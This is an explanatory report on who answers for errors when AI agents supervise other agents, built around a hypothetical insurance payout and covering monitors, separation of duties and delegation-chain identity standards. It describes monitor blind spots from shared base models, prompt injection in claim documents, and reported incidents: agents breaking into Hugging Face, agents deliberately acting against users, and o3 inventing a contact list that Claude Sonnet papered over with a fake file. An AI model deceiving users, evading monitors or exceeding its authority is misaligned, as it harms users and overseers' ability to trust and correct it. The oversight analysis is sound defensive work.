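# Who Is Accountable When AI Agents Supervise Other AI Agents

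## Who supervises and who answers in a system of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan a step, acts through tools such as a database or a payment service, observes the result and repeats the process. A chatbot only replies to prompts. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* explains that an agent also responds to the outcomes of its own actions. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. Organisations that build one often have an agent, a separate software component or an outside company supervise the other agents. When something still goes wrong, people asking who is responsible may mean either who should have stopped it or who now has to answer for it.

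In a hypothetical example, a policyholder claims $4,200 from her home insurer for a kitchen floor ruined by a slow leak. An intake agent turns her emails and photographs into a form and passes it to an assessment agent, which compares the claim with the policy. A payment agent sends the money. An orchestrator, which is an agent that divides a task among other agents (its sub-agents), runs all three. An outside vendor supplies a monitoring agent to check the other agents' actions and block, flag or escalate them. The monitoring agent runs on the same underlying language model, or base model, as the assessment agent. A named claims manager has authorized the system to pay claims of up to $5,000 without her sign-off.

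The policy excludes gradual damage. The assessment agent misreads the exclusion as applying to the leaking pipe but not to the floor, and approves the claim. The monitoring agent passes the approval, and the payment agent pays $4,200 that the insurer did not owe. No human looks at the claim until an auditor comes across it months later.

This is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute, drew on consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups about what they were running in mid-2026. The companies had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design; the main exception was coding tools. In many customer-facing systems, only one agent was active at a time. However, the report includes an internal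 claims pipeline among its examples.

### Catching the error and answering for it

Under the insurer's plan, the monitoring agent was supposed to catch the error. The orchestrator only assigns work, and the claims manager had used the limit to avoid seeing claims of this size.

That plan offers less protection than it appears to, because both agents share a base model. The chance of a wrong payment is the chance that the assessment agent misreads the clause, multiplied by the chance that the monitoring agent passes the misreading. Suppose, for illustration, that the assessment agent gets 1 claim in 100 wrong and the monitoring agent misses 1 error in 10. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of error, the insurer wrongly pays 1 claim in 1,000. But the same model produced the misreading, so the monitoring agent may be more likely to pass it than other errors. If both agents have the same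 blind spot, the monitoring agent will pass nearly every misreading, and the insurer will wrongly pay close to 1 claim in 100, about as many as with no monitoring agent.

Reid and colleagues call this risk model monoculture. Using a different base model would probably help, though perhaps less than one would hope. They cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

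None of this settles who must explain the payment and bear the cost. The insurer gave the job of catching the error to a monitoring agent. That agent may produce a log of what it checked, but like every other agent in the system, it can't answer for the error, because it has no money and no job to lose. Reid and colleagues write that an AI "is not sanctionable", and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability don't work on it. The insurer has already lost $4,200. Whether it gets any of that back from the vendor depends on their contract, and the claims manager may have to explain why she set the limit where she did.

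Oversight means watching what agents do, with the ability to understand it and intervene. Accountability is the duty to explain conduct to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. Reid and colleagues define oversight more narrowly, as keeping agent activity visible so that "operationally responsible humans" can interpret it and step in. On their definition, a monitoring agent is a tool of oversight and cannot be an overseer, however well it performs. The first, wider definition seems a better starting point, because one of the disputed questions is whether an agent can be an overseer.

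A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, in this case the insurer. The claims manager exercises part of the insurer's authority and passes it to the orchestrator, which passes it to the sub-agents. This sequence is called a delegation chain.

For a principal to be *accountable*, others must also be able to identify it, demand an explanation of what the agent did, and make it bear the consequences. The claims manager is easy to identify and can explain the limit, but she can hardly explain the reading of a clause in a claim she never saw, and nobody expects her to repay $4,200 out of her salary. The insurer is the better candidate, provided its records connect the payment to its authorisation, which depends on the insurer's tracing methods.

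Who is owed the explanation also matters. The wrong payment hurt the insurer, so the people entitled to ask about it are mostly its own managers and auditors. If the assessment agent had instead misread the clause and refused a valid claim, possibly because of the same technical fault, the policyholder would have lost money and been entitled to an explanation.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean several things, and arguments about AI agents go wrong when people use the word in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm and military human-AI teams, reproduces a plainer version from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which distinguishes what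 made the event happen, whose duty it was to do something about it, who is liable and who is answerable.

For causal responsibility, Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The set for the $4,200 payment might contain the misreading, the monitoring agent's pass, a sign-off limit above $4,200, and the payment agent's access to the insurer's bank account. Without the misreading there would have been no error, without the pass the payment would have been stopped, and with a limit of $4,000 the claim would have waited for the manager. By this test, the manager's limit is a cause of the wrong payment just as the misreading is. Porter and colleagues chose the test partly because it does not rank causes, which avoids arguments over which cause was the most important.

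When people say that someone "has responsibilities", they usually mean role responsibility. Porter and colleagues divide it into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and say that AI systems can have only tasks. The monitoring agent therefore had the task of checking the assessment, while people or organisations had the duty to ensure that it was checked properly.

Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A duty on the claims manager to catch this particular misreading would not be achievable, because the design kept the claim away from her. A duty to choose the limit carefully, or to sample paid claims every month, passes easily. So would a duty to test the monitoring agent on the insurer's actual exclusions before relying on it, but the vendor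 might assume the insurer would do this testing while the insurer assumed the vendor already had. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI systems, lists unassigned duties as a known type of failure, along with duties that are duplicated or that nobody communicates.

Legal responsibility means liability to a legal sanction, which according to *What's my role?* can be an order to pay compensation, some other legal order, or punishment. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. The candidates in the insurance case are therefore the insurer, the vendor and possibly individual people. Porter and colleagues describe causal responsibility as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer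 answers for an employee's negligence. This difference matters for delegation because, if vicarious responsibility is possible, an organisation cannot clear itself merely by showing that it did nothing to bring about an outcome.

Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two parts, being an author of what happened and being open to blame for it. Causing something is not enough for either. The claims manager helped to cause the payment, but blaming her seems unfair if she set a sensible limit on the best information she could get. It would seem fair to blame her if she knew that the monitoring agent used the same base model and had seen it miss the same errors before, as it would to blame the vendor if it knew and kept quiet. Perhaps everyone acted reasonably, in which case nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility and there is what philosophers call a responsibility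 gap.

Porter and colleagues argue that the agents cannot be blamed because AI systems are not voluntary actors and so cannot choose not to act as they do. This reason is debatable, since an agent that declines an instruction looks, from outside, a little as if it is choosing. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that reason alone, because other philosophers reach it by arguing that AI systems lack consciousness, sentience or understanding.

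### Three tiers of governance, and a claimant with an agent

So far the insurer has had some authority over every agent involved. Deployments differ in how far this holds, and Reid and colleagues sort them by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets the objectives and permissions of every agent and can apply any control across the whole system. The insurer's system belongs here. The vendor's involvement does not by itself change that, because Reid and colleagues treat a vendor that runs an agent for an organisation as deploying it jointly with that organisation. This is reasonable as long as the insurer has authority over the monitoring agent. If the vendor can replace the base model or loosen the checks without asking the insurer, it is hard to argue that the insurer governs every agent.

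Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow shared rules. An agreement covers matters such as obligations, disputes and liability, and shared infrastructure handles messages, identities and logs. The participants may write the rules together, or one party may set them for everyone, as an online marketplace does. Each organisation still governs its own agents but has no direct control over anyone else's.

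In *open environments* no common authority exists. Agents deal with strangers, and the default is distrust, although participants can adopt common standards voluntarily.

Suppose that the claimant also uses an agent, a personal assistant that she asks to get her floor paid for. The insurer has changed nothing, yet its system now includes an agent that it does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn against this mistake of classifying a system under singular governance because the organisation expects a human on the other side. They also say that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, which does not quite fit this case, because the customer's decision caused the change. Presumably they would reply that the insurer made its decision when it opened the claims form to the public.

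If the claimant logs in and the insurer's terms of use cover agents, the arrangement is federated, with the insurer setting the rules. It can require her agent to name the person it acts for and to complete a fixed form. Misunderstandings can still happen. Suppose the form asks for the date of the damage. The insurer means the day the leak began, but her agent enters the day she noticed the wet floor. The leak now looks sudden, so no one raises the exclusion, and the insurer pays the same $4,200 although no agent has misread the policy. Reid and colleagues call it semantic divergence when both sides use the same field name but attach different meanings to it.

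An investigator now needs records from both sides, but the insurer holds only its own. The claimant is another principal, and she may not know what her agent wrote for her.

If instead her agent fills in the public web form without declaring itself, the insurer is in an open environment, even if its staff don't know it. Nobody can enforce disclosure, and capable agents increasingly defeat the tests that websites use to tell people from software. The submitted documents might contain hidden instructions for the assessment agent to ignore the exclusion, an attack known as prompt injection. The claimant could have added them, or a stranger could have planted them on a web page that her assistant read.

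The insurer can still restrict its own agents by giving them fewer tools, holding them to fixed procedures and treating everything that comes in as untrustworthy. It cannot hold the other side's principal accountable if it cannot find one. But the insurer's own accountability is almost unchanged, because its agents made the payment under a limit that its manager set.

### The dispute

People can agree on every fact in the insurance case and still disagree about what such a system needs. Some hold that a human or an organisation must always answer, however many agents stand in between. Others hold that supervision built into the system, with checks divided among agents, components and organisations, can replace a single responsible overseer. Critics of divided supervision reply that it only moves responsibility elsewhere, and can hide it. These positions can overlap. *Intelligent AI Delegation*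 (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, and warns that when responsibility spreads across many parties it becomes hard to see who is culpable. Yet its remedy is largely technical, with strict roles, bounded permissions and auditing built into the way agents hand work to one another.

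## How supervision is divided among agents, components and organisations

Companies hand much of the supervision of AI agents to software because people cannot keep up. Suppose the insurer's agents process 600 claims a day, and each claim generates 20 messages and actions. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of those 12,000 steps would need 100 hours. The insurer would need about a dozen reviewers to read each day's output, and those reviewers could assess the claims instead.

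On 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI developers to study their models, testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee. He warned that the speed and volume of agent activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He also wanted policymakers to have reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

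Investigators face the same problem after an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, he said there was so much data that nobody could have worked out what happened without AI.

Hiring more reviewers would probably help less than the arithmetic suggests. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face a fast stream of approval requests come to over-trust the system, get tired and approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *span of control* from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. For agents, it means the number one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate, which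 depends on the task and on how serious a mistake would be.

Most designs let software do the routine checking and decide what reaches a person. They differ in what the supervisor can see and stop, who sets it up, who gets its reports, and what happens when nobody acts on them.

### An orchestrator over its sub-agents

The claims manager gives the orchestrator a goal, some tools and a spending limit. The orchestrator splits the goal into tasks, starts a sub-agent for each one and writes its instructions. When a sub-agent returns a result, the orchestrator can accept it, send it back or give the task to another sub-agent. At the end, it combines the results and reports to the claims manager.

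A supervisor mostly sees results. The reasoning behind them is spread across the separate contexts of several agents, and an error in it may leave no visible trace. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. A supervisor that read only the confirmation would see a valid booking. If the chatbot had to complete a form, the empty airport field would stop the booking agent until someone supplied the answer.

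An orchestrator can stop the sub-agents it started, but if someone stops the orchestrator, its sub-agents may keep running with nothing in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every sub-agent, and that the platform set time limits and cap the number of agents as a backup. They also recommend giving each sub-agent narrower permissions than the orchestrator has and checking authority again before every privileged action, since agents tend to treat requests from above as authorised.

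The organisation appoints the orchestrator, but the orchestrator appoints and instructs the sub-agents, so a bad plan may go unchecked. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that system, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest one reason for this. Models have a bias towards agreeing and following instructions, so a sub-agent may be reluctant to challenge a request.

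If a sub-agent raises a question and no person answers, the orchestrator can answer it itself and carry on. Because the orchestrator has a task to finish, it is a questionable choice for deciding when work should stop.

### A monitoring agent that flags or blocks

A monitoring agent checks other agents' work without doing any of the task. One commercial example is Watcher, which Apollo Research launched in February 2026. Apollo studies AI models that deceive people to pursue their own goals. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2026), calls such models a new kind of insider threat.

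Watcher checks a coding agent's actions before they are carried out. Inc. Russia reports the steps as described by a member of Apollo's technical staff. A fast general filter checks each proposed action and passes any that seem suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action automatically or ask a human to confirm it. Watcher looks for risks such as data leaks and unauthorised file deletion. This arrangement presumably saves money as well as attention, since the more expensive check runs only on actions the filter flags.

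Watcher can block an action because it runs before the action is taken. A monitoring agent that reads logs afterwards can only flag what has already happened, which is still useful if someone can reverse the action. For example, an insurer may be able to recall a payment within the hour, but not a customer's medical details once they have been disclosed.

Monitors can also use evidence other than the proposed action. Many read the agent's written reasoning, which Reid and colleagues consider one of the best tools available even though it doesn't always match the strategy the model follows. The company Goodfire sells a product that applies small classifiers to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a closed model would depend on the provider for it. Inc. Russia reports that the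 technology blogger Simon Willison is sceptical of AI monitors and prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools. Network logs seem a sensible addition to AI monitors because they record the traffic regardless of what the agent wrote about its intentions.

In the insurance case, the vendor chooses the monitoring agent's model and default rules, while the insurer decides which actions pass through the agent and who receives its alerts. Someone also has to decide what happens to a claim flagged when the recipient is away for the weekend. Holding it by default makes a policyholder with a valid claim wait until Monday for payment, while releasing it means the claim is paid before anyone reviews the alert.

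Reid and colleagues propose to limit how much each reviewer handles and to track signs of overload, such as how long items have waited in the queue and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow or pause low-priority agents, or the organisation must add reviewers. They also insist that reviewers be able to stop an agent and roll back its actions, not just approve them.

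### Supervising a network of agents

Some harms are visible only across many actions. If 50 agents each take slightly more than their share of a common resource, every request may look reasonable on its own. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes an automated supervisor for such cases. A logging layer records each agent's actions, the information it had and the reward it received. A management layer searches the logs for harmful patterns that nobody designed, such as hoarding or collusion, and intervenes. The operators choose the thresholds, which set the balance between false alarms and missed detections.

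To trace responsibility, the system maps which agents influenced which, then works backwards from a bad outcome and scores each agent's contribution. An expanded version of the paper, Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, gives a formula for agent $i$'s share of responsibility for an event $e$:

$$\rho_i(e)=\frac{\sum_{p\in P_i(e)}0.8^{|p|}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p\in P_j(e)}0.8^{|p|}}$$

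Here $P_i(e)$ is the set of causal paths from the agent's actions to the event, and $|p|$ is the length of a path. Each extra step reduces a path's weight by a fifth. The links in a path are statistical, because the system adds one when an earlier event helps to predict a later one.

If we treat the wrong $4,200 payment as a single path from the intake agent through the assessment and monitoring agents to the payment agent, the formula assigns 34% of the responsibility to the payment agent, which did exactly what its instructions required. The monitoring agent gets 27%, and the assessment agent, which misread the policy, gets 22%. The intake agent gets the remaining 17%. The formula measures influence and closeness to the outcome, which may help an engineer decide where to intervene, but it doesn't measure fault. Because the agents' shares always add up to 100%, it also assigns no responsibility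 to the manager who set the limit or the vendor that supplied the monitor.

The supervisor's interventions become progressively harsher. At first, an agent with a high score loses some reward for 25 steps. If the agent receives two penalties within 100 seconds, the supervisor loads a small extra network that suppresses rule-breaking choices. If the supervisor detects possible collusion, it weakens the communication links between the agents involved. After three separate alerts within 300 seconds, it freezes the agents' learning and opens a dashboard so that a human operator can intervene.

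If no operator lifts the freeze, it ends automatically once the rate of violations drops below its average for the past seven days. After a week with many violations, that average is high, so the freeze can end while violations are still frequent. The conference version is more cautious on this point: in high-stakes settings, an alert can pause critical operations while ethics boards or experts give their view.

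Alqithami tested the conference version in a simulation where agents compete for a limited resource and are penalised for hoarding. The 16 configurations varied the number of agents (10 or 50), the penalty, what the agents could observe, and whether the system redistributed part of the resource. According to the abstract, interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations, with up to 100 agents. The basis for this claim is unclear, because the methods section lists only 10 or 50 agents, and the results table gives average reward and inequality, with no count of hoarding and no run without the framework for comparison.

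The table shows that one policy can have opposite effects in networks of different sizes. Redistribution lowered inequality in all four comparisons with 50 agents but raised it in three of the four with 10 agents. In one 50-agent setting, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, fell from 0.162 to 0.019. In one 10-agent setting, it rose from 0.005 to 0.117.

The expanded version provides much better evidence because its 87,480 simulated runs include a baseline of agents trained by a standard method without the framework. The framework reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of 324 settings, but the median reduction was 11.9% of the baseline share. The supervisor took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. When a tenth of the agents were adversarial, its top-ranked suspect was correct 97% of the time on average. In these simulations, the framework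 was much better at identifying culprits than at reducing compromised interactions.

These simulated agents learn from rewards while they operate. A smaller reward won't change the behaviour of a language-model agent that is no longer being trained, so an insurer could adopt the logging and the throttled links but not the penalties.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long required different people to request and approve a payment. Reid and colleagues say organisations can extend this practice, among others, to agents without reinventing it.

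In the insurance case, the assessment agent would propose a payment and have no access to the bank account. An approver would compare the proposal with the policy and the evidence, and could reject it but not change the amount. The payment agent would execute only proposals with a valid approval, and an auditing agent would later sample completed payments and report to the insurer's internal auditors. The auditing agent could see the whole record, rather than one proposal at a time as the approver does, but could not stop payments already made.

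Some of these roles don't need an agent. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which agents handle placeholders instead of real customer data, and ordinary software checks whether an agent may output a value before inserting it. This software suits the executing role because it can enforce a fixed rule the same way every time, though it can't judge whether a leak was gradual or sudden.

Whoever controls the permissions, usually the organisation's own administrators, appoints the supervisors here. If that person or team lets the orchestrator start and instruct both the proposer and the approver, a single agent effectively controls both sides of the check. Sharing a base model also weakens the separation between proposer and approver, for the same reasons that apply to the monitoring agent.

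The main advantage of this design is that if the approver does not respond, no payment goes out. With auditing, by contrast, payments stand if nobody reads the audit. Human approval can also involve less scrutiny than it appears to. The claims manager, for example, approves a whole class of payments in advance by setting a limit.

### Peers that check one another

Agents of equal standing can also supervise each other. In a common version, several agents see the same material, answer the same question, read each other's answers, discuss them and vote. No agent can stop anything alone unless the organisation has given each one a veto.

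Redundancy can greatly reduce errors. If three agents each get 10% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on only 2.8% of claims. As with the monitoring agent, a shared blind spot would cancel that gain.

Discussion among agents can make matters worse. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Weng and colleagues in which leading models shifted substantially towards the apparent majority view. The organisation can counter this with little effort by hiding the other answers until every agent has given its own, varying the order in which agents speak, and assigning one agent to dissent.

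The AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, shows how peer checking can fail. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Instead of pointing out that the list did not exist, Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after it, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list, and stopped only when a person intervened. The agents came from different companies, so mixing models wasn't enough to prevent this.

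When a group of agents decides by vote, the organisation that sets up the group chooses its members and the voting rule, which also determines what happens when an agent fails to respond or the vote is tied. The agents report mainly to one another. Unless the organisation names a person to receive reports of disagreements, the group can settle every dispute internally without anyone outside knowing about it.

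### An outside party

A marketplace operator supervises agents that belong to other organisations. It sees what they do on its platform, and its terms of use let it restrict or expel them. The AI Village's operator banned o3 after the agent had repeatedly spread false information for months. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy, but point out that it came after the damage and covered only that platform. Participants can report problems to the operator, but if the operator ignores the reports, each organisation has to protect itself or leave.

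Evaluators usually have more information than other supervisors but less power to intervene. METR, for example, can publish its findings, but only the companies running the agents can switch them off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, for its Frontier Risk Report, the organisation had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It studied the companies' monitoring as well as the models. The Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

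METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They would try to find out which safeguards were active, whether different instances of a model colluded, and how training might have produced the behaviour.

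Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, and could observe training and talk to staff. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

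That objection seems right in the insurance case, where nobody would call an auditor independent if the claims department hired it and could end its contract. Direct payment alone is less of a concern, since companies generally pay their own financial auditors. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Until someone does, an evaluator who reports a serious problem to the company may have no clear right to tell anyone else, even if the company does nothing and the agents keep running.

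Auditors also cannot make an organisation act on their findings unless a law or contract requires it to. They generally see only the records the organisation kept, so if an insurer never logged its monitoring agent's checks, its auditor would have little to examine.

### Who is left at the end

Each design eventually runs out of supervisors, and the person or organisation at that point is the natural candidate to answer for the outcome.

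| Design | What the supervisor can stop | If nobody responds | Human or organisation left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator over sub-agents | Any sub-agent it started | It fills the gap itself and carries on | The deploying organisation, and the manager who set the goal and limits |
| Monitoring agent | An action, if the monitor sits in its path; otherwise it can only flag | The action waits or goes ahead, depending on the default | The person who receives the alerts, or the deploying organisation if it named no one |
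| Separation of duties | Any action without a valid approval | The action waits, but an unread audit changes nothing | The organisation that assigned the roles, and any person who holds the approving role |
| Peers that check one another | Whatever the voting or veto rule allows | The rule decides | The organisation that chose the agents and the rule |
| Outside party | A marketplace operator can expel agents from its platform; evaluators and auditors can usually only report | The agents keep running | The organisation that runs the agents; the outside party answers only for its own checks |

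## How an agent's action is traced back to whoever authorised it

When the auditor discovers the wrong $4,200 payment, she has to find out which agent made the mistake and at which step, which Reid and colleagues call causal attribution. She also has to find out who authorised the agent to pay, which they call principal attribution. She can succeed at one and fail at the other. If the payment agent logs in to the bank with an account that five departments share, she may know which agent paid but not who authorised it. If the insurer recorded every permission and the agents' final outputs, but not their intermediate steps, she can name the manager who authorised the payments but may never find the step that went wrong.

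### The records behind one payment

The insurer needs a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. It might run 40 copies of the assessment agent at once, all with the same model and instructions, so a log entry that names only "the assessment agent" doesn't show which copy acted. Operators also keep editing an agent's instructions. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, proposes separating the part they edit from the part that acts and giving both the same identity, so that edits don't disturb the audit trail. Xi has tried this in a pilot platform for financial institutions and in coding agents, but not yet in production.

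Each identity then needs a named owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. Delegation expires at a set time unless the owner revokes it sooner. In that scheme the owner also grants the right to act, but in a company the owner and the person granting it would often be different people. The head of claims technology might own the payment agent while the claims manager gives it the authority to pay, so the company needs to record both names.

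Authority should shrink as it passes down the chain. The claims manager lets the orchestrator pay claims of up to $5,000. The orchestrator should let the payment agent make one payment of $4,200 to one policyholder within the next hour, and should not let the assessment agent make any payments. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit what an agent can do with each resource, for example letting it read certain rows of a database but not change them. They suggest separate rules on which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be good at its own task but a poor judge of other agents.

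Checking an agent's authority before each privileged action matters because its permissions can change while it is working. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets a procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the responsible person realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

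*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a stricter check. Before an agent commits to a transaction, the system looks up the agent's current authority in the organisation's records. It then sets the amount aside against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. Setting the amount aside prevents overspending when many agents pay at the same time. Suppose the insurer has $6,000 left in its daily budget for automatic payments, and two agents check the budget at the same moment before each pays $4,200. Without this step, both checks would pass and the insurer would overspend by $2,400.

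The last requirement is a log of the whole chain, including the agents' messages and intermediate results. For the $4,200 payment, the records might look like this:

| Record | Entry for the $4,200 payment |
|---|---|
| Identities | Assessment agent 17 approved the claim, monitoring agent 4 passed it and payment agent 9 paid it |
| Owners | The head of claims technology for the assessment and payment agents; a named contact at the vendor for the monitoring agent |
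| Permissions | Claims manager to orchestrator: pay claims of up to $5,000. Orchestrator to payment agent 9: pay $4,200 to this policyholder, once, within the hour |
| Check at payment | Limit still $5,000; permission still valid; single-use credential issued |
| Log | The policy wording that assessment agent 17 received, its conclusion that the exclusion covered the pipe but not the floor, the monitoring agent's pass and the bank's confirmation |

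With these records, identifying the principal takes a few minutes. The insurer authorised the payment through its claims manager, and every check on the payment agent's authority passed. But the manager meant the system to pay only valid claims, and no credential can enforce that condition, because the assessment agent wrongly judged the claim to be valid.

The monitoring agent's entry is weaker evidence if the vendor keeps the record. When a chain spans more than one company, Reid and colleagues want each company to sign its own agents' records with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce, and to add them to a shared log that reveals tampering. A signature commits the vendor to one account of what happened, but it doesn't prove that the vendor's agent checked the exclusion.

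### When the trail leads to nobody, or to the wrong person

Shared accounts make it easy to lose track of the principal. If the payment agent uses the same bank login as the refunds department's agents and an overnight accounting script, the bank's record shows only the account name, and the auditor has to guess whose agent sent the money. Using an employee's login is arguably worse, since the record then shows the name of a person who may have had nothing to do with the payment.

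An agent with its own login can leave the same gap if it serves several principals. If the claims manager and the complaints manager both give work to payment agent 9, its identity doesn't show which of them asked for a particular payment, so the insurer has to record the principal for each task. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants whose work affects several people, found systems that tie records to the principal, but it lists preserving the authorisation through to a consequential action as an open problem.

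Sub-agents can also keep acting after their orchestrator is shut down. Suppose the claims manager notices bad approvals and shuts down the orchestrator at noon, but a payment agent the orchestrator started pays another claim at ten past. The log traces that payment to the manager, although she had already withdrawn her authority. A shutdown signal helps only if every sub-agent receives and obeys it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a system detects suspicious behaviour, it should also cancel credentials throughout the delegation chain. The bank would then refuse the payment agent's requests even if the agent kept running.

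The trail can also lead to someone who approved nothing. Suppose the intake agent, which has no right to pay anyone, tells the payment agent that the claims manager has approved $4,200. The payment agent, which does have that right, treats the message as an order and sends the money. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to it, since they rarely question instructions. The intake agent might have misunderstood an email, or a claimant might have hidden the message in an attachment. Either way, an auditor who looks only at permissions will blame the manager, because the payment agent's authority came from her.

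A relayed approval is at best a report that someone approved. The payment agent, or preferably ordinary software that controls access to the bank account, should check for the approval itself, such as a signed entry from the claims manager naming the claim and the amount. This check can still fail if the intake agent can start a new agent with more permissions than its own. Reid and colleagues therefore add the rule that no agent may delegate more authority than it currently has.

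### What the identity standards cover

Reid and colleagues say that when one organisation governs every agent, mature standards can already close the gaps in tracing an action to whoever authorised it. That seems right for a single step of delegation. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give an application limited access to an account through a token. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how this works for an agent. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and a server issues a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. The new token shows the insurer's payment system that the orchestrator is acting for the claims manager.

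Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the human who started it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that OAuth tokens can list the successive parties, one nested inside another. But listing them doesn't limit the authority each one receives, and OAuth has no mechanism for calculating and enforcing a narrower permission at every step. Nor does it restrict combinations of permissions. An insurer's agent might have good reasons to read customers' medical details and to send email, but the insurer would want to stop it from doing one right after the other.

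Agents may also pass tokens along. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) warns that tokens can travel further than the user authorised, particularly in pipelines where agents don't all work at the same time. It proposes tying delegation to the human operator's biometric data, so that the system can verify the human behind each sub-agent's request. This might suit a few high-stakes tasks. Although it would prove who started the chain, it wouldn't prove that this person wanted the particular action that resulted.

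The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), published by Google, lets agents from different companies communicate. *AIP* (2026), which proposes its own identity protocol, objects that A2A agents declare their own identities on cards that nobody vouches for. It also says that when one agent delegates to another, A2A neither verifies the first agent's authority nor records the delegation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a later survey, says A2A standardises both authentication between endpoints and broad categories of permission. An insurer using A2A could therefore verify which server it was dealing with, but would need something else to verify that an agent on that server was authorised to settle a particular claim for $4,200.

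*AIP* uses a token, rather than a self-declared card, and adds a block to it at each delegation. In its own tests, each block added 340 to 380 bytes, the overhead was less than 0.1% of the total running time, and the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. If those results hold elsewhere, overhead is not the main obstacle, but companies would still have to agree on a format. *AI Identity* reports that a project at the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence and industry guidelines both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to business adoption.

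Payments are further along, judging by the protocols that *Provable Authority* lists. Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns a user's authorisation into a signed mandate specific to the contents of the transaction, so a mandate for $4,200 would not cover $4,800. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout. These protocols were designed for purchases rather than insurance claims, but a signed approval for one payee and one amount would have stopped the payment agent from acting on the intake agent's false message.

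### How accurately AI finds the mistake

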